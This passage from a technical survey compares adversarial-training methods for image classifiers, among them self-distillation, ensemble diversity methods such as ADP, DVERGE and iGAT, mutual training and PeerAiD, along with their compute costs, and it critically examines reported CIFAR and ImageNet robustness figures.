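On ResNet-18, the labels help more than the averaging does. Adding them to averaging raises AA accuracy by another 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. On WRN-34-10, averaging helps more, and adding the labels to it raises AA accuracy by only 0.13 and 0.24 points while lowering clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.6. The results on Tiny-ImageNet follow the same pattern. The 0.13-point gain is no larger than chance variation, since the robust accuracy of ADR networks under PGD had a standard deviation of 0.13 points over five runs. Wu, Wang and Chen reused the ResNet-18 settings for the larger network, so better-tuned labels might help it more.

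Averaging with AWP matches averaging with ADR on ResNet-18, without any soft labels. On WRN-34-10, averaging with AWP is better on both measures, with clean accuracy higher by 4.5 and 5.7 points, but ADR takes less computation than AWP. Combining averaging, AWP and ADR gives the highest AA accuracy in every column of the table, up to 55.26% on CIFAR-10 and 31.60% on CIFAR-100, but clean accuracy on WRN-34-10 is about a point lower than with averaging and AWP alone.

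Wu, Wang and Chen also compared ADR with distillation from a separate teacher on CIFAR-100. In their comparison, all with ResNet-18, ADR reaches 28.50% AA accuracy, RSLAD 26.70%, IAD 25.84% and ARD 25.65%. But the ADR figure includes averaging and AWP. With the labels alone, ADR reaches 26.87%, about the same as RSLAD, and its clean accuracy of 56.10% is 1.6 points below RSLAD's. Matching RSLAD's AA accuracy without a separate teacher is a good result, although RSLAD did better with the stronger teacher in Li, Liu and colleagues' comparison.

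Starting training with a more robust copy doesn't help much. When Wu, Wang and Chen started ADR from a finished PGD-AT network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.41% to 83.66%, but AA accuracy fell slightly, to 50.11%.

### Averaging predictions instead of weights

Yu and colleagues' method, Self-Guided Label Refinement (SGLR), needs no second set of weights. It averages the network's past predictions instead:

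$$\tilde p_t = \alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\big(\lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(x')\big), \qquad q = r\,\tilde p_t + (1-r)\,\mathbf{y}$$

The average includes predictions on both the clean and the attacked image. Storing one prediction for each CIFAR-10 training image takes 500,000 numbers, less than a twentieth of the number of weights in a ResNet-18. SGLR is a single-network method because it uses only one network, even though that network learns from its own earlier predictions.

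The table gives Yu and colleagues' comparison for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Temporal ensembling also averages past predictions, but adds a term that keeps new predictions close to them.

| Training | Clean, best (%) | AA, best → last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 80.7 | 47.7 → 40.2 |
| Plain label smoothing | 82.2 | 48.4 → 44.6 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.4 | 50.6 → 49.6 |
| SGLR | 82.9 | 51.2 → 50.2 |
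| AWP | 82.1 | 50.6 → 49.9 |
| Dong and colleagues' labels | 82.9 | 49.1 → 48.8 |
| Self-distillation with SWA | 84.7 | 49.3 → 49.4 |

Plain label smoothing halves the drop in accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last, but adds only 0.7 points at the best checkpoint. SGLR adds 3.5 points there and loses only one point by the last checkpoint. On CIFAR-100, SGLR raises clean accuracy from 53.9% to 56.9% and AA accuracy from 22.7% to 27.5%, with a drop of 0.8 points by the last checkpoint.

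Softness doesn't explain why the learned labels work better than plain smoothing. At $r = 0.2$, the most robust setting in Yu and colleagues' tests, an average prediction of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 gives a label of 0.933 for cat, 0.049 for dog and 0.018 for truck. Plain smoothing at the same level gives 0.867, 0.067 and 0.067. The learned label is harder, but it still shows that a cat looks more like a dog than a truck. Zi and colleagues' experiment with RSLAD supports this, because their student became less robust when every wrong class got the same probability.

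Yu and colleagues offer a theorem that soft labels reduce how much a network memorises about its training labels. But the theorem concerns mixing a label with a uniform distribution, which is plain label smoothing, so it doesn't explain the advantage of learned labels.

Increasing the weight on the network's own predictions soon hurts performance. At $r = 0.8$ and a temperature of 1, clean accuracy fell to 69.1%, compared with 83.5% at $r = 0.2$. ADR gives its averaged copy a weight of up to 0.95 without a similar drop, perhaps because it raises the weight gradually and always gives the true class the highest probability.

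In another test, Yu and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. With hard labels, the network eventually fitted nearly all of these labels. With SGLR, training accuracy stayed below the share of images that had kept their original labels, so the network memorised few of the wrong ones. SGLR also brought confidence closer to accuracy under PGD, reducing the average mismatch at the last checkpoint from 0.43 to 0.10. Under Square Attack, however, the mismatch at the best checkpoint rose from 0.07 to 0.20. The network may have become underconfident on images that this weaker attack barely changes.

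SGLR's gain over PGD-AT looks more than twice ADR's partly because the AA accuracy of Yu and colleagues' baseline is 1.1 points lower. The trained ResNet-18s reach similar AA accuracy on CIFAR-10: 51.2% for SGLR, 50.85% for ADR with averaging and 50.75% for the consistency method. Squeeze training, which uses neither an averaged copy nor past predictions, reached 50.50% with similar clean accuracy.

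### An earlier copy that steers the update

An earlier copy of a network can also guide its training without supplying the main label. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023) observed in *Learn from the Past* that an attack computed on a network's current weights is less effective against an earlier state of that network. Their method, LAST, keeps an earlier state as a proxy. At each step, the proxy first trains on the attacked images, and LAST then uses the proxy's new weights to correct the main network's update. A self-distillation term stabilizes the proxy's updates.

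Liu and colleagues report AA accuracy gains over PGD-AT of up to 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 20.3% on CIFAR-100. Both figures are for a limit of 16/255, where baseline accuracy is much lower than at 8/255, and the second is presumably a relative gain. They aren't comparable with the gains of one to four points reported for the other methods at the usual limit.

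## Ensembles and networks trained together

LAST guides a network's training with an earlier state of the same network. Other methods use networks that differ from the start. Ensemble adversarial training uses the additional networks only to make adversarial examples for the one classifier it trains. ADP, DVERGE and iGAT train an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined into one prediction. Mutual adversarial training and PeerAiD train networks side by side that learn from each other's outputs, and only one of them has to run after training. An ensemble needs the most computation in use because every member processes every image. Generalist avoids this by merging its networks' weights into a single network.

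### Adversarial examples from other networks

Adversarial training takes much less computation with a single-step attack than with PGD, but the resulting network can look more robust than it is. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an Inception v3 network trained this way on ImageNet. Its error rate was 26.6% under the single-step attack. The same attack computed on a different, undefended network raised the error rate to 36.3%, although attacks usually work best on the network they were made for. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised it to 64.8%. Training had made the network's gradients misleading near each image, so the attack used in training produced weak examples.

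Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks. For each batch, it picks a source at random, either the network in training or one of a few fixed, ordinary networks, and replaces half the batch with adversarial examples made on that source. The network in training can't weaken the examples that come from fixed networks.

Tramèr and colleagues tested Inception v3 with attacks generated on networks not used in training. Under the most damaging attack, the error rate was 51.2% without a defence, 40.8% after single-step adversarial training and 34.0% after ensemble adversarial training with two fixed networks. Adding a third fixed network lowered it only to 33.4%, so generating training attacks on a separate network matters more than using a variety of networks. The error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 23.6% with two fixed networks and 24.2%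 with three.

A larger network trained this way came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers couldn't see the defences. The method gives little protection against an attacker who knows the weights. Error rates under the single-step attack with a random start stayed about as high as before. Under the plain single-step attack, the network with three fixed sources had an error rate of 43.3%, higher than that of the network with none. PGD-AT directly addresses attackers who know the weights.

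### Why disagreement might help

The average of an ensemble's predictions can still be right when an adversarial example fools one member, and even when it fools most members, provided they make different mistakes. Suppose an adversarial picture of a cat fools two of three networks, each of which gives "cat" 0.2 and a wrong class 0.8. The third network gives "cat" 0.8, "dog" 0.1 and "truck" 0.1. If both fooled networks choose "dog", the average gives "dog" 0.57 and "cat" 0.40. If one chooses "dog" and the other "truck", each wrong class gets 0.30 and "cat" wins with 0.40.

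Ordinary training produces little useful disagreement, because networks trained on the same images tend to share weaknesses. An attacker who knows all the members also doesn't need to rely on transfer, since PGD can use the gradient of their averaged output to find a change that fools enough of them at once. Diversity makes such a change harder to find but doesn't rule it out.

### ADP spreads out the wrong answers

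Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, train the members to agree on the true class and disagree about the rest. With $F^k$ for the output of member $k$ and $\bar F$ for the average of all $K$ members, the loss for adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) is

$$L_{\text{ADP}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{CE}\big(F^k(x),y\big) - \alpha\,H\big(\bar F(x)\big) - \beta\,\ln\det\big(M^{T}M\big)$$

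Here $H$ is entropy, and column $k$ of the matrix $M$ holds member $k$'s probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 0 if two columns are identical and 1 if all are perpendicular. If one member gives the wrong classes "dog" and "truck" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.2, the cosine between the two columns is 0.8, so the determinant is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. It would be 1 if the first member gave "truck" a probability of 0 and the second gave "dog" a probability of 0.

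The entropy term is necessary because the determinant depends only on how each member divides its probability among the wrong classes, not on how much probability they get in total. Pang and colleagues proved that without this term, the loss is lowest when every member puts all its probability on the true class. When three members are trained with both terms on ten classes, each member ideally gives some probability to three of the nine wrong classes, with no overlap between members. Which three classes each member uses can differ from image to image.

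ADP does not itself use adversarial examples and adds only about 10% to training time. The table gives results for three very small networks (ResNet-20s) on CIFAR-10. The larger limit, 0.02, is about 5/255.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD, limit 0.01 (%) | PGD, limit 0.02 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 93.22 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| With the entropy term | 93.26 | 43.2 | 26.8 |
| ADP, both terms | 93.44 | 48.4 | 30.4 |

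At the larger limit, the entropy term alone provides 20 of the 24 points gained. On its own it works much like label smoothing, although Pang and colleagues found that it also makes the members more diverse. The attack was weak by current standards, since it took ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, which is only just enough to get from the original image to the limit.

### DVERGE separates the members' weaknesses

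Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued in *DVERGE* that diverse outputs are a poor proxy for diverse weaknesses, and described the ensembles from earlier diversity methods as still highly non-robust. DVERGE finds each network's weaknesses and trains the other networks in the ensemble not to share them.

It takes a source image $x_s$, say a truck, and a target image $x$, say a cat. It then uses PGD to change the truck slightly so that member $j$ processes it like the cat:

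$$x'_j = \arg\min_{z}\,\big\|h_j(z) - h_j(x)\big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $h_j$ gives the values in one hidden layer of member $j$. The result still looks like a truck, but member $j$ tends to call it a cat. Every other member $i$ then trains to label it correctly:

$$L_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{CE}\big(F^i(x'_j),\,y_s\big)$$

where $y_s$ is the label "truck". A more direct approach would train member $i$ to give "cat" as little probability as possible, but that loss has no lower bound and training could diverge. The members first train on clean images. After that, they take turns, with a new randomly chosen layer in each epoch.

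This resembles adversarial training, except that no member trains on attacks against itself. A member can therefore keep using fragile features, as long as they differ from those of the other members. This helps clean accuracy, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that attacks hardly transfer between members. The ensemble becomes more robust to attacks made on other networks, and this robustness grows with the number of members. For robustness to an attacker who knows the weights, the researchers combine DVERGE with adversarial training.

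### Attacks on the whole ensemble

Several papers show that ensembles provide little protection against attacks that take every member into account. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak defences, including an ensemble of specialists, were not much harder to fool than their components. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) trained two ordinary wide networks as an ensemble, and its robust accuracy fell close to zero when the attack ran long enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined ADP and other published defences with stronger attacks. Its discussion of another defence built from several networks describes how easy it is to make mistakes when combining the networks into one target for the attack. Such mistakes make the ensemble look robust.

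Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, used AutoAttack to test six kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10, each with eight ResNet-20s, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. With averaged outputs, ADP had 35.53% accuracy and DVERGE 39.20%. The ADP members had probably also been trained on attacked images, because ADP without such training had only 30.4% under a weaker attack at a smaller limit. TRS, which smooths the members and makes their gradients differ, had 9.10%.

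Accuracy under PGD can also overstate an ensemble's robustness, depending on how the ensemble combines its outputs. With averaged outputs, GAL, another method that makes the members' gradients differ, had 41.72% accuracy under PGD and 36.76% under AutoAttack. When the ensemble instead took the highest probability that any member gave each class, accuracy was 31.95% under PGD and 9.26% under AutoAttack.

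### When two networks beat one, according to iGAT

Deng and Mu also offer a theorem on why an ensemble should do better than a single network. It concerns ambiguous pairs, which are two examples that lie close together but belong to different classes. According to the theorem, two networks combined by averaging or by taking the higher probability make fewer errors on such pairs than one network does on average.

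The main assumption is that the networks are confident when right and only mildly wrong otherwise. Suppose there are two classes, and a network gives the true class at least 0.6 when it is right and the other class at most 0.6 when it is wrong. Averaging one right and one wrong network then gives the true class at least $(0.6+0.4)/2 = 0.5$, so the average is right or at worst tied. The theorem also requires that, with probability at least 42.5%, a network gets one example of the pair right and mistakes the other for the same class. It assumes a smooth loss and covers only simple fully connected networks.

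The theorem explains how averaging can help, but it doesn't account for an attacker. An attack on the average can make one member badly wrong, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. The theorem also assumes all the networks come from the same family, so the ensemble has about twice as many weights as the single network it is compared with. It therefore doesn't show that two networks beat one network of twice the size.

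### How iGAT shares out adversarial examples

Interactive global adversarial training (iGAT) starts from an ensemble trained with another method, such as ADP, and fine-tunes it. It attacks the combined output with PGD and assigns each attacked image to one member for training. The members are ranked by the probability they give the true class, and a member with rank $r$ among $N$ receives the image with probability

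$$p_r = \frac{2^{N-r}}{2^N-1}$$

With eight members, the one that handles an image best gets it about half the time, the next a quarter of the time and the last 0.4% of the time. Each member therefore trains mostly on images it already handles fairly well, as the theorem assumes.

iGAT adds a penalty of $-\ln(1-p_{\max})$ on images that the ensemble misclassifies, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability that any member gives to any class. Deng and Mu intend this to restrain the member that is most confidently wrong. As printed, however, the maximum includes the true class, so the term can also penalise a member that is confidently right when the others are wrong.

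The table lists their clean accuracy, then AA accuracy, both with averaged outputs. CLDL measures diversity using both predictions and gradients, and SoE is designed to use the prediction of its most confident member.

| Ensemble of eight | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, with iGAT | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, with iGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.14 / 35.53 | 84.96 / 40.36 | 60.46 / 17.37 | 60.17 / 17.88 |
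| DVERGE | 85.12 / 39.20 | 85.48 / 39.48 | 63.09 / 17.27 | 63.14 / 18.59 |
| CLDL | 84.15 / 37.04 | 85.05 / 37.14 | 58.09 / 15.52 | 59.63 / 14.36 |
| SoE | 82.19 / 32.68 | 81.05 / 34.50 | 62.60 / 15.90 | 63.19 / 16.16 |

Only ADP on CIFAR-10 improves much, gaining 4.8 points of AutoAttack accuracy and 2.8 points of clean accuracy. The other changes in AutoAttack accuracy range from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.8. The advertised improvement of "up to 17%" is relative, and corresponds to ADP on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under PGD rises from 39.63% to 46.27%.

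The assignment rule contributes to that gain. Under PGD, the ADP ensemble's accuracy was 42.60% when iGAT assigned images at random and 41.31% when it favoured the members that did worst on each image. Random assignment gives a little under half of the full improvement. Without the penalty, accuracy was 42.32%.

### Mutual adversarial training

Networks trained together can also teach each other. In mutual adversarial training (MAT), which Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Adversarial Training*, introduced, two networks start from random weights, and PGD attacks each of them separately. The first network's loss is

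$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_1(x'_1),y\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_2(x)\,\|\,f_1(x'_1)\big)$$

where $x'_1$ is the image attacked to fool the first network and BCE is MART's boosted cross-entropy. The second network's loss is the same with the roles exchanged. Each network thus acts as an ARD teacher for the other while it is still learning. In the published algorithm, the gradient also flows through the partner's clean output, so the loss pulls that output towards the attacked one, as in TRADES.

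The table lists clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, then accuracy under 100-step PGD and under CW, a logit-based attack. MAT's figures are for one of its two networks, and the other performs almost identically.

| Method | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.21 / 49.52 / 49.47 | 86.50 / 50.72 / 51.88 |
| TRADES | 81.48 / 52.26 / 49.92 | 84.92 / 55.58 / 54.36 |
| MART | 83.07 / 53.47 / 50.03 | 83.62 / 56.49 / 53.28 |
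| MAT | 81.22 / 57.17 / 51.54 | 85.00 / 59.02 / 55.41 |

Under PGD, a ResNet-18 trained with MAT is 7.7 points more robust than one trained with PGD-AT and 3.7 points more robust than one trained with MART. Under CW, the differences are only 2.1 and 1.5 points. MAT takes its main loss from MART, whose apparent advantage over TRADES under PGD disappears under AutoAttack. Liu, Lau and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, so the CW figures are the better measure of MAT's advantage.

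They also compared joint training with learning from an already trained teacher of the same design. Two robust networks trained together reached higher robust accuracy than a student with a fixed robust teacher. With an ordinary network as the partner, clean accuracy was high but robustness was lower. The two MAT networks still differed after training, as one had 57.16% accuracy on PGD examples made to fool it and 63.49% on those made to fool its partner.

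A larger version handles several kinds of attack. Three specialists each train against one kind, and a fourth network, the generalist, learns from all of them. The best generalist withstood every attack on 48.0% of CIFAR-10 images, a reported gain of 13.1 points over the 34.9% for a single network trained on whichever attack raised its loss most. The best baseline, a single-network method called MSD, reached 47.0%, so the generalist was one point more robust than MSD and 3.4 points more accurate on clean images.

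### PeerAiD's specialised tutor

MAT treats its two networks alike, whereas in *PeerAiD* (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2024) one network is the student and the other only teaches it. Like IAD, PeerAiD addresses a problem with fixed teachers, which make more errors on the student's adversarial examples as training goes on. PeerAiD trains its teacher on those examples from the start.

With $P$ for the tutor and $S$ for the student, the attack raises $\mathrm{KL}(P(x)\,\|\,S(z))$, as in RSLAD. Both networks then train on the resulting image $x'$:

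$$L_P = \gamma_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(P(x'),y\big) + \gamma_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x')\,\|\,P(x')\big)$$

$$L_S = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x'),y\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x')\,\|\,S(x')\big) + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

These formulas omit the temperatures. The last term comes from TRADES. PeerAiD doesn't attack the tutor during training, so it needs only one attack per image, while MAT needs two.

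Jung and colleagues compared the tutor with two teachers that had finished training, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The last column gives the robust accuracy of each one's student.

| Network that guides the student | Clean (%) | Attacked itself (%) | On images attacked to fool the student (%) | Its student under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeerAiD's tutor | 75.63 | 0.00 | 69.19 | 29.69 |
| Fixed robust teacher | 57.30 | 24.15 | 39.46 | 24.48 |
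| Fixed ordinary teacher | 75.48 | 0.00 | 43.05 | 14.39 |

The tutor is as accurate as an ordinary network on clean images, and its accuracy drops only six points on images altered to fool its student. But PGD aimed at the tutor itself fools it every time, because it has learned to handle only the changes that fool one particular student. It therefore can't serve as a robust classifier, and each new student needs a new tutor.

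High accuracy on the student's attacked images isn't enough to make a good teacher. The ordinary teacher is slightly more accurate on these images than the robust teacher, but its student is ten points less robust. The attacked images differ because the three students differ, but the ten-point difference in robustness is too large to ignore.

In Jung and colleagues' main comparison on CIFAR-10, PeerAiD's ResNet-18 reached 85.01% clean and 52.57% AA accuracy. RSLAD reached 81.00% and 51.03%, and self-distillation with SWA reached 83.99% and 50.12%. On Tiny-ImageNet, PeerAiD reached 55.19% and 21.67%, compared with 50.47% and 20.01% for self-distillation. PeerAiD also uses weight averaging, and without it AA accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell to 20.00%. With averaging added, RSLAD, IAD and AdaAD still scored below PeerAiD, reaching at most 19.62%.

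The ranking changed when Li, Liu and colleagues retrained these methods for their CGARD comparison, and PeerAiD's ResNet-18 fell behind RSLAD and AdaAD on CIFAR-10. One reason is that RSLAD and AdaAD had a robust WRN-34-10 as their teacher, whereas Jung and colleagues had mostly given them a teacher the same size as the student. The change of teacher doesn't explain why PeerAiD's own AA accuracy fell by 2.3 points, because PeerAiD doesn't use a pretrained teacher. A lack of weight averaging might explain the drop, but Li, Liu and colleagues don't say whether they used it.

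PeerAiD doesn't seem to benefit from a large tutor. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student reached 57.63% clean and 26.99% AutoAttack accuracy with a WRN-34-10 tutor, slightly below the 59.35% and 27.33% it reached with a ResNet-18 tutor. PeerAiD is therefore most convincing when no good robust teacher is available.

*CARD* (2026) adapts the teacher after an ordinary round of adversarial distillation, once the student is frozen. It uses the frozen student's outputs to refine the teacher, which then improves the student further. The teacher therefore learns from a stable student instead of one that changes at every step.

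### An ensemble or one larger network?

Most ensemble papers compare $N$ networks with another ensemble or with a single member, which has only a fraction of the weights. Grefenstette and colleagues ran a closer comparison on CIFAR-10, between two WRN-28-10s and one WRN-28-15. The single network has slightly more weights than the pair, because the number of weights grows with about the square of the width. They trained each design three times and tested the best networks with up to 500 attack steps.

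The pair was more robust than the single wide network, but only when the training attacks targeted the pair's average output and both members were updated together. Averaging two separately trained networks did not provide the same benefit. A jointly trained pair is arguably one network with two branches that meet at the output, so the result may be better evidence about how to arrange a given number of weights than about the value of separate networks. It also dates from 2018, two years before AutoAttack was available to test it.

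*ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies* (2018) found less benefit from joint training. Two ResNet-20s trained jointly on attacked images had 75.75% clean accuracy, compared with 75.11% for one, and were barely more robust. When the networks also added random noise to their internal values, the pair was more robust than a single wide network with slightly more weights. That comparison is harder to interpret because noise can interfere with the attack's gradients.

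Training ensemble members separately adds little robustness for the extra computation. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) trained eight robust ResNet-20s from different starting weights and picked one at random for each prediction. A single member had a robust accuracy of about 62% under a limit on the sum of squared changes, and the ensemble raised this by less than 3%. For comparison, Waseda and colleagues raised the AA accuracy of TRADES by 3.2 points and its clean accuracy by 3.1 when they replaced a ResNet-18 with a WRN-34-10, which is about four times as large. The attacks and networks differ between the two studies, so the comparison is only rough.

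An ensemble might still improve the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020) found that an ensemble of eight networks trained at a limit of 0.22 matched the robust accuracy of one network trained at 0.5. Training at a smaller limit reduces clean accuracy less. However, the single network was not eight times as large, and a larger one would probably have had higher robust and clean accuracy too.

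The iGAT results allow a rough comparison under AutoAttack (AA) between ensembles and a single network of similar total size. Eight ResNet-20s have about two million weights in total, close to the size of one MobileNet-V2. The best of these ensembles on CIFAR-10, ADP with iGAT, has 84.96% clean and 40.36% AA accuracy. The MobileNet-V2 that Li, Liu and colleagues trained with plain PGD-AT has 5.0 points lower clean accuracy and 4.8 points higher AA accuracy, a trade-off similar to that of raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 in TRADES. The training recipes differ, but these results don't suggest that eight small networks are better than one of their combined size.

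## What the methods cost and whether the comparisons are fair

An ensemble needs more compute than a single network every time it classifies an image, whereas a teacher or companion network adds none once training ends. Most multi-network methods therefore add compute mainly during training, and few papers report how much. Counting the operations in one training step gives a rough measure of how much the methods differ.

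### Counting forward passes

Let F be the compute needed to pass one image forward through the student. Assume that the gradient with respect to the input takes another F, and that a full backward pass, which also gives the gradients for the weights, takes 2F. An ordinary training step then takes 3F per image. Each attack step needs a forward pass and an input gradient, so ten-step PGD-AT takes 20F for the attack and 3F for the weight update, or 23F. That is almost eight times the compute of ordinary training, a little below the nine times that Bartoldson and colleagues give. TRADES takes 27F because its attack needs one more forward pass for the clean output, and it trains on both the clean and the attacked image.

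The table adds a teacher that costs ten times as much to run as the student. These are illustrative counts, not measurements.

| Method | Attack | Other teacher passes | Weight update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | none | 3F | 3F |
| PGD-AT | 20F | none | 3F | 23F |
| AR-AT | 20F | none | 6F | 26F |
| TRADES | 21F | none | 6F | 27F |
| ARD | 20F | 10F | 3F | 33F |
| SAAD | 20F | 30F | 6F | 56F |
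| AdaAD | 220F | 10F | 3F | 233F |
| CGARD | 220F | 30F | 3F | 253F |

Getting one label from the teacher, as ARD does, adds less than half to the compute PGD-AT needs. Following the teacher's gradient at every attack step, as AdaAD and CGARD do, multiplies that compute by ten or more. If the teacher needs $k$ times as much compute as the student, ARD needs $(23+k)$F and AdaAD needs $(23+21k)$F.

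Training a network ten times the student's size with PGD-AT would take 230F, about the same as AdaAD. The larger network would probably be more robust than the student, so AdaAD is worth the computation only when the finished classifier has to be small.

### Measured time and memory

Waseda and colleagues timed four methods on ResNet-18 with one graphics card. Relative to PGD-AT, a batch took 1.15 times as long with AR-AT, 1.51 times with TRADES and 1.50 times with LBGAT. The count gives 26/23, or 1.13, for AR-AT, which is close to the measured figure, but only 1.17 for TRADES. This is probably because the TRADES code recomputes the clean output at every attack step instead of storing it, which would raise its total to 36F, or 1.57 times that of PGD-AT. An inefficient implementation can thus add more time than an extra network of the same size. The times varied widely between batches, and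 for LBGAT the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

Lee and Chung measured the speed and peak memory of several distillation methods on CIFAR-10. The table converts their speeds into hours for the 200 epochs they used.

| Method | Epochs per hour | Hours for 200 epochs | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 17.76 | 11 | 4.7 |
| IAD | 10.93 | 18 | 4.7 |
| RSLAD | 10.93 | 18 | 4.7 |
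| SAAD | 4.83 | 41 | 26.3 |
| AdaAD | 1.23 | 163 | 26.8 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 1.17 | 171 | 26.8 |

AdaAD took 14 times as long as ARD, twice the ratio in the illustrative count. The count would give a ratio of 14 if the teacher needed about 47 times as much computation as the student. The largest teacher in Lee and Chung's experiments has 33 times as many weights as a ResNet-18. IAD's extra time is consistent with its second teacher query, which uses the attacked image. RSLAD needs only one query, so the count doesn't explain why it was as slow as IAD.

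SAAD is almost four times as fast as AdaAD because it replaces the teacher in the attack with an approximation. It computes the teacher's logits and the gradient of the true-class logit $\ell_y$ once, on the clean image, and then estimates that logit for any change $\delta$:

$$\ell_y(x+\delta) \approx \ell_y(x) + \lambda\,\nabla_x \ell_y(x)\cdot\delta$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If the clean logit is 5 and the correction is −0.8, the attack uses 4.2 and leaves the teacher's other logits unchanged. This saves time but almost no memory, because SAAD still has to run one backward pass through the teacher.

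### Cheaper attacks

The attack accounts for 20F of PGD-AT's 23F, so shortening it saves more compute than removing a small companion network. Adversarial training with one attack step takes about 5F, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero within a few epochs while accuracy under the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute much of this failure to the fixed size of the attack step. One network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 did well against single steps of 6/255 but badly against steps of 2/255. It had learned to resist changes of some sizes and not others. SORA therefore draws a random step size for every number in the image, between zero and a maximum that it updates after each batch:

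$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max}, \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)$$

Here $v$ is a running average that compares the input gradients before and after the step. It is close to 1 when the loss is almost linear, which allows large steps. If $v$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the maximum step size shrinks from $10\alpha_0$ to $2\alpha_0$. The second gradient adds little computation, since the weight update already requires a backward pass through almost the whole network.

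Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA avoids the collapse on many datasets and architectures with the same settings. They compare it mainly with other fast methods, so it isn't a substitute for the strongest ten-step training. But the compute for a distillation method that uses 233F per step could instead go to many less demanding alternatives, including several training runs with different settings.

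### Who pays for the teacher

None of these counts includes the teacher's own training. Suppose the teacher trains with PGD-AT for as many steps as the student, at 230F per step. If $n$ students share it, each ARD student costs

$$33\text{F} + \frac{230\text{F}}{n}$$

per step. A single student costs 263F, each of ten students 56F, and each of fifty 38F. For someone who downloads a published teacher, the second term is zero. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they answer different questions. A company that wants one small classifier and already has a suitable teacher should count 33F. A researcher who asks whether two networks are a better use of compute than one should count the teacher as well.

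*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) takes reuse further by training many students in one run. The students are parts of one large network, made by reducing its depth, its layer width or the expansion inside its blocks. There are more than $10^{19}$ such students, and all share weights with the full network, which is also their teacher.

ProARD first trains the full network with TRADES for 300 epochs, then samples students and trains them with the RSLAD loss in three stages of 120 epochs. The first stage varies only the width, the second also varies the depth, and the third varies all three dimensions. When students of every size were sampled from the start, both small and large students did poorly. The gradual schedule raised the accuracy of the best ResNet student by 13% and the robustness of the most robust one by 14%. To choose a student for a given device, ProARD trains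 a small predictor on 2,000 measured students, uses it to estimate the accuracy and robustness of the rest, and runs an evolutionary search for the best one within a limit on computation.

Mousavi and colleagues report that, for fifty devices, ProARD needs one-sixtieth of the GPU hours of RSLAD. This is surprising, because fifty separate RSLAD runs take fifty times the GPU hours of one, so a sixtyfold saving means that the whole ProARD run, with its 660 epochs, takes fewer GPU hours than a single RSLAD run. They don't explain the figure, but the RSLAD total may include training a new WRN-34-10 teacher for every device, which nobody would do in practice.

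The students are competitive. On CIFAR-10, the selected ResNet student reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 54.2% under PGD, compared with 86.0% and 52.6% for a ResNet-50 trained with RSLAD. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 4.8 points higher and its robust accuracy 0.6 points lower. Mousavi and colleagues tested only with FGSM and PGD, so the students' robustness under AutoAttack is unknown. Sharing one run among many students is a sensible way to reduce the compute that distillation needs, even if the true saving is much less than sixtyfold.

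### Extra data and larger single networks

A teacher can also pass on information from data that the baseline doesn't train on. In Lee and Chung's experiments, the WRN-28-10 teacher with 63.38% AA accuracy trained with 100 million images generated by a diffusion model. Its students train only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, but their soft labels come from a network that trained on many more.

Lee and Chung's table lists seven teachers, all from RobustBench, and shows what happens when single networks are trained directly on the generated images.

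| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | AA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 84.59 | 55.54 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 13 | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| WRN-28-10, older recipe | 36 | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| WRN-28-10, newer recipe | 36 | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

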